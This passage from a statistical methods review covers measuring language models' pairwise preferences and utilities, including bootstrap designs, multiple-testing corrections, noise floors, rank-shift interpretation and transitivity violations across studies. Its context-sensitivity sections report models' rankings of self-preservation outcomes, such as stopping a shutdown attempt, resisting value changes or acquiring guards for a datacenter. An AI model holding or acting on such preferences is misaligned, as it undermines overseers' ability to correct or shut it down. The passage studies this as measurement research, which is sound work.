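All these calculations treat each answer as independent evidence, which is right if the researcher wants to know how this model responds to this exact prompt. But usually the researcher wants to know about news articles in general and has written only one sentence to represent them.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which questions the researcher happened to ask and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. Repeated sampling reduces only the second part. The same split applies to wordings. If the true difference between two items varies from one wording to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, the error in estimating the average over all wordings is roughly:

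| Design | Choices | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 20 samples | 20 | 0.41 |
| One wording, 2,000 samples | 2,000 | 0.30 |
| 20 wordings, one sample each | 20 | 0.29 |

A researcher learns slightly more from twenty choices spread over twenty wordings than from 2,000 choices under one wording. The usual formula would give the second design a standard error of 0.03, a tenth of the true standard error. Miller found a milder case in real data. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the shared passages.

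Reading the choice rate from the token probabilities removes the randomness of the answers but not the differences between wordings. Lowering the temperature can increase those differences. In an example by Miller, the rates for a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0, each rate becomes either 0% or 100%, and the variance between questions triples.

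### The bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on data sets drawn at random from the original one. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* draws people, so some appear several times and others not at all. A study of one language model has no people to draw, so the researcher has to decide what to draw instead.

Drawing individual answers within each pair reproduces the standard errors above, with all their limits. To cover the choice of wording as well, the draw has to take whole wordings, just as Kaplan draws whole questions together with all six paraphrases of each. For a study that put the same ten wordings through two conditions, the steps are:

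1. Draw ten wordings at random from the ten, with replacement.
2. Collect all the answers to those wordings from both conditions, counting a wording twice if it came up twice.
3. Fit the utilities in each condition and record the shifts.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the recorded shifts as the confidence interval.

A wording that favors A at baseline will probably favor A in the news article too, so using the same draw in both conditions cancels most of that effect in the subtraction. If the estimates from the two conditions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 across wordings, pairing halves the variance of the difference compared with separate draws. Even with pairing, the interval will be somewhat too narrow because ten wordings are a small sample.

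Items should also be resampled when they represent a larger class. If 14 human-life outcomes shift by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40 between items, the standard error of that average as an estimate for human-life outcomes in general is 0.40/√14 = 0.11. Asking more often about the same 14 won't reduce it much. A researcher who cares only about these 14 has no reason to resample them.

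When all 20 answers to a pair favor A, every sample the bootstrap redraws from them contains only answers that favor A, so the bootstrap treats the choice rate as known exactly. Drawing new answers from the fitted choice rates avoids this, but the result then depends on how good the fit is. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* found in simulations that bootstrap intervals can themselves be inaccurate, and advises limited confidence in them.

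### Comparing conditions pair by pair

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does not require estimating utilities. For each pair, it takes the first-listed item's total wins across both conditions and calculates how many would be expected in the baseline if the choice rate were the same in both. It then sums the differences between observed and expected baseline wins over all pairs and compares the sum with its standard error. Trhlik and colleagues used it to compare contexts, with 105 pairs of countries in each test.

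In the example, A beat B 22 times in all, so the expected baseline count is 11 and the observed count is 3 higher. The baseline count is 1 below expectation for B over C and 2 above for A over C. The sum is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4, with a standard error of 2.6 and a p-value of 0.12.

The −1 is negative only because B comes before C in the list. If the items are listed as A, C, B, that pair counts wins for C instead, and the same choices give a sum of 6 and a p-value of 0.02. With the order B, A, C, they give a sum of −2 and a p-value of 0.44.

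The test looks for a change in one direction relative to the order in which each pair is listed, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Any order fixed in advance keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, so the significant results of Trhlik and colleagues are still valid, but there may be real changes behind some of their non-significant ones. It makes sense to choose the order based on the hypothesis, for example by listing the poorer country first in every pair. Listing each pair's baseline winner first is a mistake if the winner comes from the same data, because some of those wins were luck and will shrink or disappear in any second sample.

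*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) gives a test without this weakness. Its statistic adds up the squared differences between the two conditions' choice rates, minus a correction for the amount expected from sampling noise alone. Squared differences can't cancel, so the order of the items doesn't matter. To get a p-value, the researcher pools the answers for each pair, randomly reassigns them to the two conditions, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of reshuffles with a statistic at least as large as the original. For the three-item example it is 0.11. The likelihood-ratio test gave 0.04 on the same data, and the difference is roughly the gain in sensitivity from assuming a single scale.

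If the number of items doubles, the test needs half as many comparisons of each pair to detect a given average difference in choice rates. Rastogi and colleagues also proved that assuming only a weak or moderate form of transitivity (a consistent ranking without a utility scale) does not reduce the number of comparisons needed. Assuming a full Thurstone model might reduce it by a factor of up to about the square root of the number of items, but they leave open whether any test achieves that.

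Each pair needs at least two answers in each condition. If a researcher asks about every pair once in each condition and half of the answers differ, the language model could be choosing at random in both conditions, or it could have firm preferences that reversed for half of the pairs. Without a model of the choices, one answer per pair in each condition can't distinguish these cases, however many pairs there are.

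### Correcting for many tests

With 50 outcomes and ten pairs of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues had 500 possible rank shifts to test for each language model. At the 5% level, about 25 of them would look significant if no preference had changed.

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarms across the whole set of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Trhlik and colleagues used, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 5% times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and flags that result and all those before it.

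Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, uses limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three pass. Holm's method uses limits of 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so two pass. Controlling the false discovery rate is usually better for listing which preferences changed, because a few false entries do little harm. Holm's method is safer for a single headline claim, such as that a model came to value its own survival more.

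The correction has to include every comparison the researcher made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies it to all pairwise comparisons by default so that users can't pick a subset. With 500 tests, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.0001 to pass. A bootstrap with 1,000 refits can't measure a probability that small, so the study needs more refits or a normal approximation.

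Two problems remain after any correction for multiple comparisons. First, forty-nine significant shifts in the same direction may still be a single finding about the anchor. Second, the results that pass tend to be overestimates, because random error pushed some of them past the significance threshold. For example, Kaplan chose one type of behavior for closer study after a first run showed a drop of about 18 percentage points. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points.

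### The noise floor

Significance tests account only for the noise included in their formulas. A direct way to check for other noise is to run the whole analysis on conditions that should not differ and measure the change between them.

The first control is to run the baseline twice. Kaplan took two samples from each of 40 language model versions. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. The rate of safe answers typically differed by about 3 points between the two samples. The second run should be on a different day and a different server, because readings of one unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. If the change being tested is a round of training, the researcher should also repeat the training with a different random seed.

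The rerun is especially useful when averaging absolute shifts, because noise alone makes that average positive. If each shift has a standard error of 0.34, utilities that haven't changed will appear to move by 0.27 on average. Squared shifts are easier to correct. If the root-mean-square shift is 0.5 between conditions and 0.3 between two runs of the baseline, the real root-mean-square shift is about √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4.

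The other two controls, paraphrase and temperature, change something that shouldn't matter. Trhlik and colleagues applied both to the country preferences of Llama 3.3 70B. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a country by an average of 0.21 places out of 15, and paraphrasing moved it by 0.36. Changing the writing context moved it by 1.03 places on subjective traits, where the effects were largest.

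Wording affects this model's preferences by more than sampling noise would explain, though less than context does. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test found about as many differences as chance would produce, but a test on the ranks found differences in 40 of 450 cases after correction for the false discovery rate, and pure noise should have produced almost none. Trhlik and colleagues tried only one alternative wording per context, so other wordings could have given a figure different from 0.36. With ten paraphrases, a researcher could check whether the effect of context exceeds the largest effect of wording or only the average one.

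The number of significant results is a poor measure of how large the changes are, because it also depends on the noise. When Trhlik and colleagues had the same model answer without reasoning first, the gap between richer and poorer countries varied less between contexts, by about 1.3 places instead of about 2. But 41 of the 60 tests were significant, up from 22, because the answers were more consistent.

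### Reading rank shifts

Ranks can exaggerate a change or hide it, depending on how closely the items are spaced.

| Item and nearest rival | Lead before | Lead after | Choice rate before | Choice rate after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | 0.02 | −0.03 | 51% | 49% | Changes |
| Isolated item | 1.50 | 0.10 | 93% | 54% | Stays the same |

The second change is 28 times as large as the first, but only the first appears in a list of rank shifts. If seven items are spaced 0.02 units apart, the lowest has to gain just over 0.12 to pass all the others.

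Close pairs also swap by chance. If the true difference is 0.05 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.08, each fit gets the order wrong 27% of the time, so two runs of an unchanged model disagree about the order 39% of the time. A bootstrap helps avoid mistaking these swaps for real changes by showing how much an item's rank varies across refits, but a change in rank still doesn't measure how far the item's utility moved.

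Spacing can therefore distort comparisons between domains. Trhlik and colleagues found the smallest rank shifts among world events, a domain that includes nuclear war, mass extinction and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. They note that these outcomes lie very far apart with little in between. They could move a long way without changing rank, while a slight movement could reverse the order of one life saved in Europe and one in Latin America. Rank shifts alone can't show that preferences about world events are more stable.

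Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, compresses a whole ranking into one number. Averaged over pairs of contexts and over five language models, it was 0.96 for the 50 outcomes, which sounds like near-perfect stability. But consider a ranking in which the 14 human-life outcomes occupy 14 consecutive places. Reversing their order completely, while leaving the other 36 outcomes where they are, gives

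1 − 6 × 910 / (50 × 2,499) = 0.956,

where 910 is the sum of the squared rank shifts. The correlation among the 14 is then −1. A wide range of items guarantees a high overall figure, because no change of context will put nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and those easy comparisons swamp the close ones. In the actual data, the correlation within the human-life domain fell to 0.42 for Qwen3-30B between the two contexts that differed most.

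Within-domain correlations can make a change look larger than it is when the domain is small. Among the four self-preservation outcomes, Mistral Small 4 had a correlation of 0.40 in its worst pair of contexts. With four items, moving a single outcome two places is enough to produce that value, and one swap between neighbors gives 0.80. Comparing a correlation with the noise floor helps here too. For Llama 3.3 70B's country rankings, the average correlation was 0.985 between two wordings of the same context, which gives the noise floor, and 0.924 between different contexts. The shortfall from 1 is about five times as large between different contexts, although both correlations are high.

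## What studies found when they changed the condition

Published results seem to disagree about whether a language model's utilities depend on the context in which the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues found little change across translations, typing errors and long software logs. Trhlik and colleagues found many changes when the question was part of a writing task. The results differ partly because the two teams used different measures.

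### Translations, typing errors and software logs

Mazeika and colleagues ran their stability checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Besides rewording the question and relabelling the options, they translated the English text into six other languages, changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They fitted new utilities to each version, and these were highly correlated across all versions. For comparison, they generated random utilities.

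Another experiment in the same paper gives a more useful comparison than random numbers, which are easy to beat. A language model chose on behalf of various American politicians, with prompts that began with a line such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, so one line of text can greatly change a model's choices. Those for Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, so two conditions with a correlation that high could still differ as much as the model's versions of these two politicians do.

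Correlations can also stay high when close choices change a lot. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* found 20-point shifts in choice rates after translation. For choice rates near 50%, a shift of that size corresponds to about half a unit of utility. A change that large in 18 of 500 outcomes would barely affect the correlation.

The check closest to real use put software logs in the prompt. Each log contained part of a program, a description of a fault, a request to repair it and the model's repair, followed by the usual question about two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues showed the model progressively more of the log over ten checkpoints and tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes. For GPT-4o-mini, the slopes of the seven trend lines ranged from −0.06 to 0.07, which they describe as minimal drift.

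If those slopes are per checkpoint, 0.07 adds up to 0.63 over the nine steps, or about a tenth of the full range of utilities. That would not be negligible, but it could easily be noise, because an error of about 0.4 in each fitted utility would produce slopes this far apart without any drift. Seven outcomes are also too few to show that no domain drifted.

### Five writing tasks

In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, five models each ranked 50 outcomes from six domains in all five contexts. The average correlation between contexts was 0.96, but many individual outcomes still shifted in rank. Of the 2,500 possible rank shifts (five models × 50 outcomes × ten pairs of contexts), 21.9% were significant after correction for the false discovery rate. On average, 60.8% of a model's outcomes had at least one significant shift.

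Dividing the first percentage by the second shows that these outcomes shifted significantly in about 3.6 of their ten pairs of contexts on average. The number would be four if one context differed from the other four and those four agreed. The typical pattern may therefore be one context that differs from the rest, rather than five different rankings.

The Reddit post often produced the ranking that differed most from the others. Pairs of contexts that included it had rank shifts of about 3.0 places on average, 39% more than other pairs. The bare question was the second most different. Its ranking differed from those for the news article, school essay and video script by about 2.4 places, while those three differed from one another by about 2.0. Here the bare question behaved like another, atypical context, although most earlier studies treated it as a neutral baseline.

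| Model | Significant shifts | Outcomes with a significant shift | Average shift in places | Median exchange-rate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 44% | 2.7 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 60% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 70% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that Claude is the most sensitive to context and the smaller Llama the least. The number of significant shifts supports this, but the average shift doesn't, because outcomes moved about as far in the smaller Llama as in Claude. Fewer of the smaller Llama's shifts are significant, probably because its answers are noisier. The exchange rates in the last column also support the conclusion, but they depend partly on where "no change" falls among a model's utilities.

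The domains differed as well:

| Domain | Average shift in places | Significant shifts | Average correlation within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 | 34% | 0.92 |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% | 0.88 |
| Self-preservation | 2.7 | 22% | 0.94 |
| AI agency | 2.7 | 19% | 0.96 |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% | 0.94 |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% | 0.96 |

Trhlik and colleagues name animals, human life and self-preservation as the least stable domains. The self-preservation domain has only four outcomes: the model stops an attempt to shut it down, stops an attempt to change its values, obtains 100 soldiers to guard its datacenter, or learns that a new AI will replace it. The two Llama models and Qwen ranked these four in the same order in every context. Yet 35% of the larger Llama's rank shifts in this domain were significant, so the outcomes must have moved relative to those in other domains. A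 context can apparently change how much a model favors self-preservation without changing how it ranks these four outcomes against each other.

For six of the seven world regions, Claude ranked an outcome in which an AI system "is prevented from autonomous replication and self-modification" above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. The outcome is a safety measure rather than an AI protecting itself, and a student could easily argue for it in an essay. In Reddit posts, Claude ranked owing money higher than it did elsewhere and showed a relative preference for a housing crash, perhaps because debts and crashes make better posts.

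The results are in ranks and ratios, with no shifts in units of utility, so they don't show how far an outcome moved.

### A consistent direction in the country rankings

The same team's country study gives better evidence that a task moves preferences in a particular direction, because all five models shifted the same way and noise would be unlikely to cause that. Relative to its own average, each model leaned towards the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries) in the video script and towards the richer Global North with the bare question.

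The pattern also held on Llama 3.3 70B when the wording and format changed. The table gives the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones on subjective traits, such as which country has "better vibes". A larger number means a stronger lean towards the North.

| Version | Bare question | Video script |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.68 | 0.67 |
| Paraphrased | 2.41 | 1.00 |
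| No reasoning before the answer | 3.35 | 2.38 |

The video script also leaned least towards the North at every temperature tested. In the paraphrased data, 31 of 60 comparisons between contexts were significant, compared with 22 for the original wording, so the effect of context doesn't depend on one particular sentence.

The utility study had no such paraphrase or temperature controls, so there is no noise floor for its 21.9%.

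One of the six questions asked which country has the higher life expectancy, which could hardly involve values. Claude's answers to it still differed significantly in 6 of 10 pairs of contexts, and those of Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning did so in 9 of 10. Yet Llama ranked all seven northern countries above all eight southern ones in every context. When answers are this consistent, a few switched choices are enough to make a difference statistically significant.

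### Where the factor of 2.47 comes from

The utility study's most quoted result is that exchange rates, calculated as ratios of utilities, varied across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. Sampling error, utilities near zero and comparing only the largest and smallest of five rates can all inflate this factor.

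Comparing the most extreme contexts has the largest effect on the reported factor. The exchange rate for the median pair typically differed by a factor of 1.55 between two contexts, and by 2.47 between the most extreme of the five. That increase is about what we would expect from picking the extremes. With five values from a bell curve, the distance from lowest to highest is on average 2.06 times the distance between two values picked at random, and on a logarithmic scale, 2.47 is also 2.06 times as far from 1 as 1.55 is. With ten contexts and the same spread, the factor between the extremes would be about 3.3.

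Utilities near zero also increase the factor. Using a large sum of money as the denominator reduces this problem. The average factor was then 1.92 for $1 million and 2.09 for $100 million, about a quarter less than 2.47 on a logarithmic scale. For human lives alone, the factors were 1.84 and 1.93.

Sampling error can be estimated roughly. With 20 answers for every pair of 50 outcomes, and utilities with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two fitted utilities has a standard error of about 0.07. If no preference changed at all, five contexts would then typically give these factors:

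| Utility of A | Utility of B | Factor from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | about 3 |

Sampling error explains little of the result for outcomes with utilities well away from zero, but it can produce the whole factor for outcomes near zero. The true errors may be larger than this, because Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate σ for each outcome and describe no restriction other than setting the utility of "no change" to zero.

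The researchers reran the utility study on Qwen3-30B without reasoning. The model answered the same questions the same number of times, but gave only the label of its choice. The median factor was 1.36, compared with 2.33 when Qwen used reasoning. (The paper instead compares 1.36 with 2.47, the average for all five models.) This suggests that sampling error and small utilities don't explain most of the 2.33, since they should have inflated the rerun's factor by a similar amount.

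That argument is incomplete because reasoning can also make the answers more variable. On the country questions, Llama 3.3 70B picked the same country in both orders in 87.7% of trials without reasoning and 81.6% with it. So the larger factor could come partly from reasoning about the task and partly from reasoning that strays from it.

| Qwen3-30B | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
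| Average correlation between contexts | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Significant rank shifts | 29.4% | 18.8% |
| Outcomes that moved five places or more | 29 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Lowest correlation, human life | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Lowest correlation, self-preservation | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Without reasoning, the ranking of human-life outcomes became much more stable, while the ranking of self-preservation outcomes became less stable. Rankings changed less overall, but which domain looks unstable depends on the answer format.

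Researchers could check this directly by drawing five bootstrap samples from the answers to the bare question, fitting each one and calculating the same factor. The context is identical in all five, so any result above 1 would be error. Trhlik and colleagues have released all the answers they collected, so the check would require no new queries to a model.

The factor is about 1.4 for two typical contexts with money as the denominator. If the money's utility stays the same, this is equivalent to another outcome's utility falling from 1.0 to 0.71, which lowers its choice rate against "no change" from 84% to 76%. The change is noticeable but much less dramatic than the headline number.

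### Why a log and a writing task can give different answers

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have coherent value systems, with exchange rates that describe the model, while Trhlik and colleagues argue that the rates describe the model only in a given context. The logs and the writing tasks change different things, so they don't settle the disagreement.

After a software log, the model answers a preference question that is unrelated to the program it has just repaired, and it answers with one letter. In a writing task, the choice is part of the writing. The model has to decide what a Reddit post will argue for, and it reasons in the style of the post before choosing. Similarly, an employee might give the same opinion before and after a morning of programming, but write something different in a press release.

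The style of the reasoning changed with the task. In the country study, the models named a winner about halfway through their reasoning when writing a news article, but in the last third for video scripts and the bare question. They used the most hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "seems", when answering the bare question. This shows that the models engaged with the task in a way they can't when they are given a log and answer with a single letter, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the different choices.

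The teams also measured stability differently. Mazeika and colleagues used correlations across a wide range of outcomes, and by that measure the writing tasks hardly changed preferences either. The changes appear only in the order of similar outcomes and in exchange rates, which the log experiment didn't examine in the same way. Both teams could therefore be right about what they measured.

This weakens the case for the exchange rates more than the case for a broad value system. A rate measured in one context isn't good evidence of the rate in another. GPT-4o's rate of about 10 American lives to one Japanese life comes from the question asked without any added context. With the slope of 0.5 used earlier, moving the difference between the two countries by a quarter of a unit would change the 10 to about 6 or 16. These studies don't show whether that happens, because Trhlik and colleagues didn't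 test GPT-4o and compared world regions, not countries.

According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 system card (safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview also reported that pairwise preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. They add that the test covered one model family and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. The finding is consistent with their own results, but it provides little evidence about the size of the effect in other models or scenarios.

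To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the task, a researcher could give one model three versions of the same choices: the bare question, the bare question after a finished Reddit post, and the question as part of writing that post. If only the third version shifts the utilities, the task caused the shift. Running all three with and without reasoning would show how much the answer format adds.

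### Changing who the model deals with

Kumar and colleagues changed both the model's weights and the situation. Their four sets of invented documents cover the same 1,625 scenarios and differ only in the motives of the people using AI. They trained three copies of the model on each set, using different random seeds, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on chance in training.

Besides choosing between tasks, the copies played a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. In some versions, a random device sets the return instead. Before playing, the model sees a record of ten earlier exchanges, either generous or exploitative.

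| Who decides the return, and the record | Sent by copies trained on helpful users | Sent by copies trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device, generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The same copies made all the choices in a column, so differences within it come from how the other player was described. When the other player has a generous record, the effect of the training is $1.3 for a person, $4.9 for a user of an AI assistant and almost nothing for a device. Testing only one of these descriptions would have given a misleading idea of how much the training changed the model.

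These results are sums of money, not forced choices, so they can't be converted directly into units of utility. Part of the pattern also did not appear in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. As in the first model, copies trained on exploitative users sent more to an exploitative device than to an exploitative person ($3.5 against $1.5), but copies trained on helpful users sent the device even more ($6.5).

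In the same study, the copies trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. These copies also lost the preference for helping the user over a third party, possibly because they had learned to expect helping users to lead to harm.

### Changing the weights

Researchers can also use training to change a model's preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B answer each question as six people with profiles from US census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of these questions to match the assembly's votes. On about 2,500 other questions, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

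The outcomes in the test questions came from the same set of 373 as those in the training questions, so the result shows that the new preferences carry over to new pairs, but not whether they carry over to new kinds of outcome. Agreement with a majority measures only which outcome the model prefers, not whether it now prefers that outcome as strongly as the assembly did.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports how decisive the trained models were but not which items moved. Two chat models became less decisive after training on invented documents, and the same happened in other models and with other documents. The table compares training the chat model directly with grafting, the paper's name for training an earlier version and transferring the change in weights. The percentages in brackets show how the spread of the utilities compares with the untrained model's, calculated from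 decisiveness with the bell-curve formula given earlier.

| Model and content of the documents | Decisiveness before | After direct training | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 65.3 | 30.6 (32%) | 60.1 (84%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, animal welfare | 67.7 | 56.8 (69%) | 63.4 (86%) |
| OLMo-3-32B, animal welfare | 61.3 | 31.9 to 44.2 (38% to 58%) | 63.4 (107%) |

The grafted OLMo model lost no decisiveness. Grafting worked less well for the Llama model with hidden habits, where the spread of the utilities still fell by almost half.

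The OLMo experiment also helps explain why training blurred the model's preferences. The researchers trained separate updates on the same animal welfare documents at several stages of the model's development, then added each update to the final chat model. Only the update trained before the model learned to follow instructions left the chat model's decisiveness intact. The documents alone therefore can't explain the damage, which seems to come from applying this kind of training to a model that has already learned to act as an assistant.

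The grafted OLMo model also expressed the intended concern for animals less strongly, scoring 42.4 out of 100 against 57.0 after direct training. The damage may have been smaller partly because the training had less effect. The false-facts experiment controls for this by comparing the grafted model with an earlier checkpoint from direct training that held the false beliefs to about the same degree. Decisiveness was still 60.1 for the grafted model and only 33.1 for the directly trained one.

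Decisiveness can't show whether the models trained to care about animals came to prefer outcomes that help animals. Comparing the utilities of animal outcomes before and after training could show this. The grafted copies would be better for this comparison because their scale shrank less, so an apparent shift is less likely to be a side effect of weaker preferences overall.

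## When one ranking plus noise does not describe the choices

The methods so far assume that one utility per item, plus noise, explains a language model's choices. The choices often violate this assumption. Sometimes the resulting error is small, but the fitted utilities can also shift when no underlying ranking has changed.

### What a single scale rules out

Suppose a language model picks A over B in 80% of trials and B over C in 60%. With equal, independent normal noise, these rates correspond to utility gaps of 0.84 and 0.25 units. The gap between A and C is then 1.09 units, so the language model must pick A over C in 86% of trials.

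A researcher who doubts that the noise follows a bell curve can test a looser rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if x tends to beat y and y tends to beat z, then x must beat z at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two. The rule holds if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, whatever its shape, because a larger gap in utility then means a higher choice rate. The gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so A must beat C in at least 80% of trials.

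If A beats C in only 70% of trials, no utilities can reproduce all three rates. A least-squares fit gives 74%, 53% and 76%, each 6 to 8 percentage points from the observed rate.

If each item has its own σ, the model no longer has to follow the strong rule. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and −0.2, A and B each have a σ of 0.71, and C has a σ of 2. Then A beats B in 84% of trials and B beats C in 54%, but A beats C in only 71%, because C's larger σ pulls its rates towards 50%. The strong rule requires A to beat C in at least 84% of trials, so these rates break it even though the utilities rank A above B and B above C.

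*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) shows that choices with unequal or correlated normal noise still satisfy a weaker rule, moderate transitivity. Here the rule requires A to beat C more often than the smaller of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C. Under such noise, the option with the higher average utility still wins more than half the time, so there can't be a majority cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

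| Model of the choices | How often A must beat C, if A beats B 80% and B beats C 60% of the time |
|---|---|
| Equal, independent normal noise (Case V) | exactly 86% |
| Equal, independent noise of any shape | at least 80% |
| Unequal or correlated normal noise | more than 60% |
| One ranking, followed at least half the time for every pair | at least 50% |
| A mixture of several rankings | at least 40% |

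People break the strong rule too. In an experiment that He and Natenzon describe, Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates picked a slightly larger rectangle over one of similar shape 85% of the time, but over a differently shaped one only 67%, although the two smaller rectangles had equal areas. Similar shapes are easier to compare, so a violation is evidence against equal, independent noise, but it doesn't show that the judge has no consistent scale.

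### Violations in seven language models

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong rule on seven open-weight language models and four tasks with 50 items each. The tasks were to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

For every three items, they measured how far the third choice rate fell short of the rule, counting zero when the rule held, and averaged the results. Sampling noise alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which the choice rate never falls as the gap between two items' average win rates grows, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an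 old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling different prompts could cause such violations, so they repeated the test within each of eight combinations of wording and presentation order. The excess remained for all seven models on all four tasks, but its size varied widely:

| Task | Smallest excess shortfall, in percentage points | Largest |
|---|---|---|
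| Jokes | 1.1 (Gemma 4 31B) | 5.8 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Moral dilemmas | 2.6 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 9.2 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| City populations | 0.02 (Qwen 3.6 35B) | 6.3 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Half-lives | 1.9 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 7.7 (OLMo 3 7B) |

These are averages over all sets of three items, including those with no violation, so 9 points is a lot. An excess of 0.02 points is statistically significant but would make no practical difference to a fitted utility.

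Fixing the presentation order leaves any position effect at full strength. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1.5 and 3, the first position adds 2 units, and the prompt always shows A before B, B before C, and A before C. A then beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, but A beats C only 16% of the time. These majorities form a cycle, even though the model has one ranking and the position effect is constant. Averaging over both presentation orders removes the cycle.

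The pooled test averages over the two orders, but it also mixes four wordings. The cleanest check would average the two orders within each wording. Option labels could also cause violations, because the published procedure gives each pair its own two randomly drawn letters. A tendency to pick certain letters would therefore favor one item in some pairs and not in others. Chawla and colleagues did not repeat the test with fixed labels. The violations are probably too widespread and too large to be entirely artifacts, but their exact size is uncertain.

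### Why cycles can be rare

Mazeika and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle, which fell below 1% for the largest language models they tested.

The two measures can easily disagree. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time, the rates break the strong rule by 10 points but contain no majority cycle. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own σ, so their model doesn't have to satisfy the strong rule.

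The probability of a cycle also depends on how decisive the language model is. The reported figure describes cycles in sampled preferences. If each pair was sampled once, a perfect Case V scale with three items spaced half a unit apart would produce a cycle 16% of the time, even though the scale itself is transitive. With the items spaced 2 units apart, the probability falls to 0.05%. We should therefore expect a low cycle rate when the outcomes are as far apart as kayaks and asteroid strikes.

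Cycles are more common when the options are more alike. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had language models judge different answers to the same question. GPT-4o, which Mazeika and colleagues also tested, produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%.

A cycle rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of choices between films, compares its cycle rate with the 25% that coin flips would produce with one answer per pair, and with the rate expected from a Bradley–Terry model with the fitted utilities and the same number of comparisons. Only cycles in excess of the Bradley–Terry rate are evidence against a single scale. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) develops a formal test for the rule that excludes majority cycles.

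### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on several rankings, each consistent on its own. Three rankings are enough to produce a cycle. If a model follows A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

In their mixture model, the language model first draws ranking k with probability πk, and then chooses according to that ranking's own utilities:

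P(x over y) = Σ πk Pk(x over y).

Each Pk is a Bradley–Terry choice rate with its own share of random picking. The fit allows up to five rankings, or components, and its prior favors a small number of them.

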